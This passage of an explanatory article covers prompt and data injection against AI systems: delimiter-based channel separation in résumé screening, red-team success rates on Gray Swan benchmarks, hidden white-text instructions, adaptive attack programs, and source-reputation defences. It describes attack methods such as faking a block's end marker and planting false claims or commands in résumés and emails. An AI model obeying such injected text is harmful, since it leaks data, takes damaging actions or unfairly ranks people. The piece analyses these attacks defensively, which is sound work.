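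Channel separation tries to keep instructions apart from documents, as databases keep commands apart from data. ResumeShield does a simple version of this by putting the résumé in a marked block. It first deletes any copies of the block's markers from the résumé, because an applicant could otherwise fake the end of the block and write instructions after it. The markers and an instruction not to follow any instructions between them add only about 55 tokens to the prompt.

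Stronger versions combine separation with training. In one approach, called structured queries, developers reserve special tokens that a document's author cannot produce, and train the model to follow instructions only from the part of the prompt meant for instructions. An employer that rents a commercial model usually can't train it this way.

### How often injected commands still succeed

Anthropic publishes success rates for attacks on its own models and, for one shared test, on competitors' models. The security company Gray Swan built that test with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The test reuses attacks from public competitions in which people tried to make AI agents leak data, destroy files or spend money. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models.

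The table combines results from Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered by VentureBeat. The last column gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Model | Date | Test | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Controlling a computer screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
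| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Same | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Gray Swan, 1,804 attacks | 15 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | Same | 15 | 9.2% |

The July and September results are not comparable, because Gray Swan added attacks and scenarios between them. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on the older version and 4.8% on the newer one. Within each version, the gap between Claude and its competitors is large. Anthropic has an interest in publishing such a comparison, but Gray Swan ran the September tests, and the Claude models had no safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection.

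A model's resistance to attack also depends heavily on the task. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test but often failed when controlling a screen. Fable 5.1 was also most vulnerable when controlling a screen, where an attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of success. Models that control a screen work mostly from pictures of it and would seldom detect white text on a white background, so many of the successful attacks were probably visible.

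Attacks written in advance can make a model look safer than it is. In another test, Gray Swan used earlier Claude models to train an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it on Fable 5.1 in the same scenarios. The program succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts and, with 200 attempts per scenario, at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Adding probes, which check outside text for injected instructions before the model acts on it, reduced these figures to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. The program succeeded much less often against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, even without probes, in 0.3% of attempts and seven scenarios.

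Few real attackers could practise on the exact task they wanted to disrupt, so this test probably overstates the risk. The browser results probably understate it. In late 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude browser extension against a program that combined known attack methods, and about 1% of attacks succeeded. By July 2026 none had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But in September Anthropic reported that browser attacks developed against an older Claude model still worked on newer models when they had no additional safeguards.

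OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Models also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

Even a very low success rate can matter to someone who sends the same email to a thousand people. Fable 5.1 followed 0.1% of the Gray Swan attacks on the first attempt. At that rate, a thousand emails would produce one success on average, though any particular email might work on many recipients' assistants or on none. A job applicant, by contrast, usually gets one attempt per employer.

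These rates may not apply to hidden text in rankings and reviews. The Gray Swan test counts irreversible harmful actions, such as leaking private data, whereas a hidden request to favour one camera or applicant is close to the model's normal task. Mu and colleagues suspected that safety training didn't address such requests because a favourable label looks harmless. Safeguards that block dangerous actions would not help, because the model only has to write a recommendation.

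### Why these defences miss false claims

Even perfect channel separation would not stop data injection, because the model is supposed to weigh the claims in a document. Barach treats a false claim in visible text as a verification problem, which separation cannot solve.

A filter can keep a claim in white text from reaching the model, but it does not check whether the claim is true. Hiding the text is evidence that the applicant meant to influence the software, and an employer may reasonably reject someone for it. It is much weaker evidence that the claim is false.

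Training models to ignore commands in documents may also encourage people to use persuasive claims instead, which already worked better than a fixed command in the full shopping system that Yin and colleagues built. A model needs information from outside the document to reject a false claim.

### Judging the source

Search engines usually can't tell from a page's words whether its claims are true, and a well-written lie can pass content-based spam detection. They rely heavily on the page's source instead, judging the source by its links and penalising owners who try to manipulate the results.

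AI search inherits some of this protection when it uses a conventional search engine to find pages. A page that ranks badly or has been removed from the search engine is unlikely to reach the model. Google's 2026 policy also allows it to penalise attempts to manipulate its AI answers. The evidence on how well these measures work is limited and mixed. Lily Ray's figures on companies that ranked themselves first are encouraging, but Germain's claim about a hot-dog championship reached AI answers from a personal website with little traffic.

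Comparing sources could not expose Germain's claim because it had almost no competition. Comparison can also fail when many agreeing pages all come from one marketing network, like the one Tang and colleagues mapped. It therefore depends on checking whether the sources are independent, which the articles themselves may not show. Judging sources by reputation has a similar weakness on sites such as Reddit, where a stranger's comment benefits from the standing of the whole site.

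Email providers are better placed than most readers of private documents because they handle messages from the same senders to many people. Google says Gmail automatically blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. But Figueroa points out that an attacker could take over a company's newsletter or customer service account and send hidden instructions from it. The sender's good reputation would help the attack get through.

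A recruiter has much less evidence for judging a résumé than a search engine has for judging a page. Other sites don't link to the résumé, and other applicants' résumés neither confirm nor contradict it. Penalties are also weaker. When Google removed BMW's German site, the company lost its place in every Google search, but an applicant caught by one employer can send the same file to another.

The recruiter can still check claims by calling references, confirming a degree with the university or setting a practical test. These checks take time, so employers tend to save them for shortlisted applicants. By then, a false claim may already have put one person on the shortlist and kept a more honest applicant off it.
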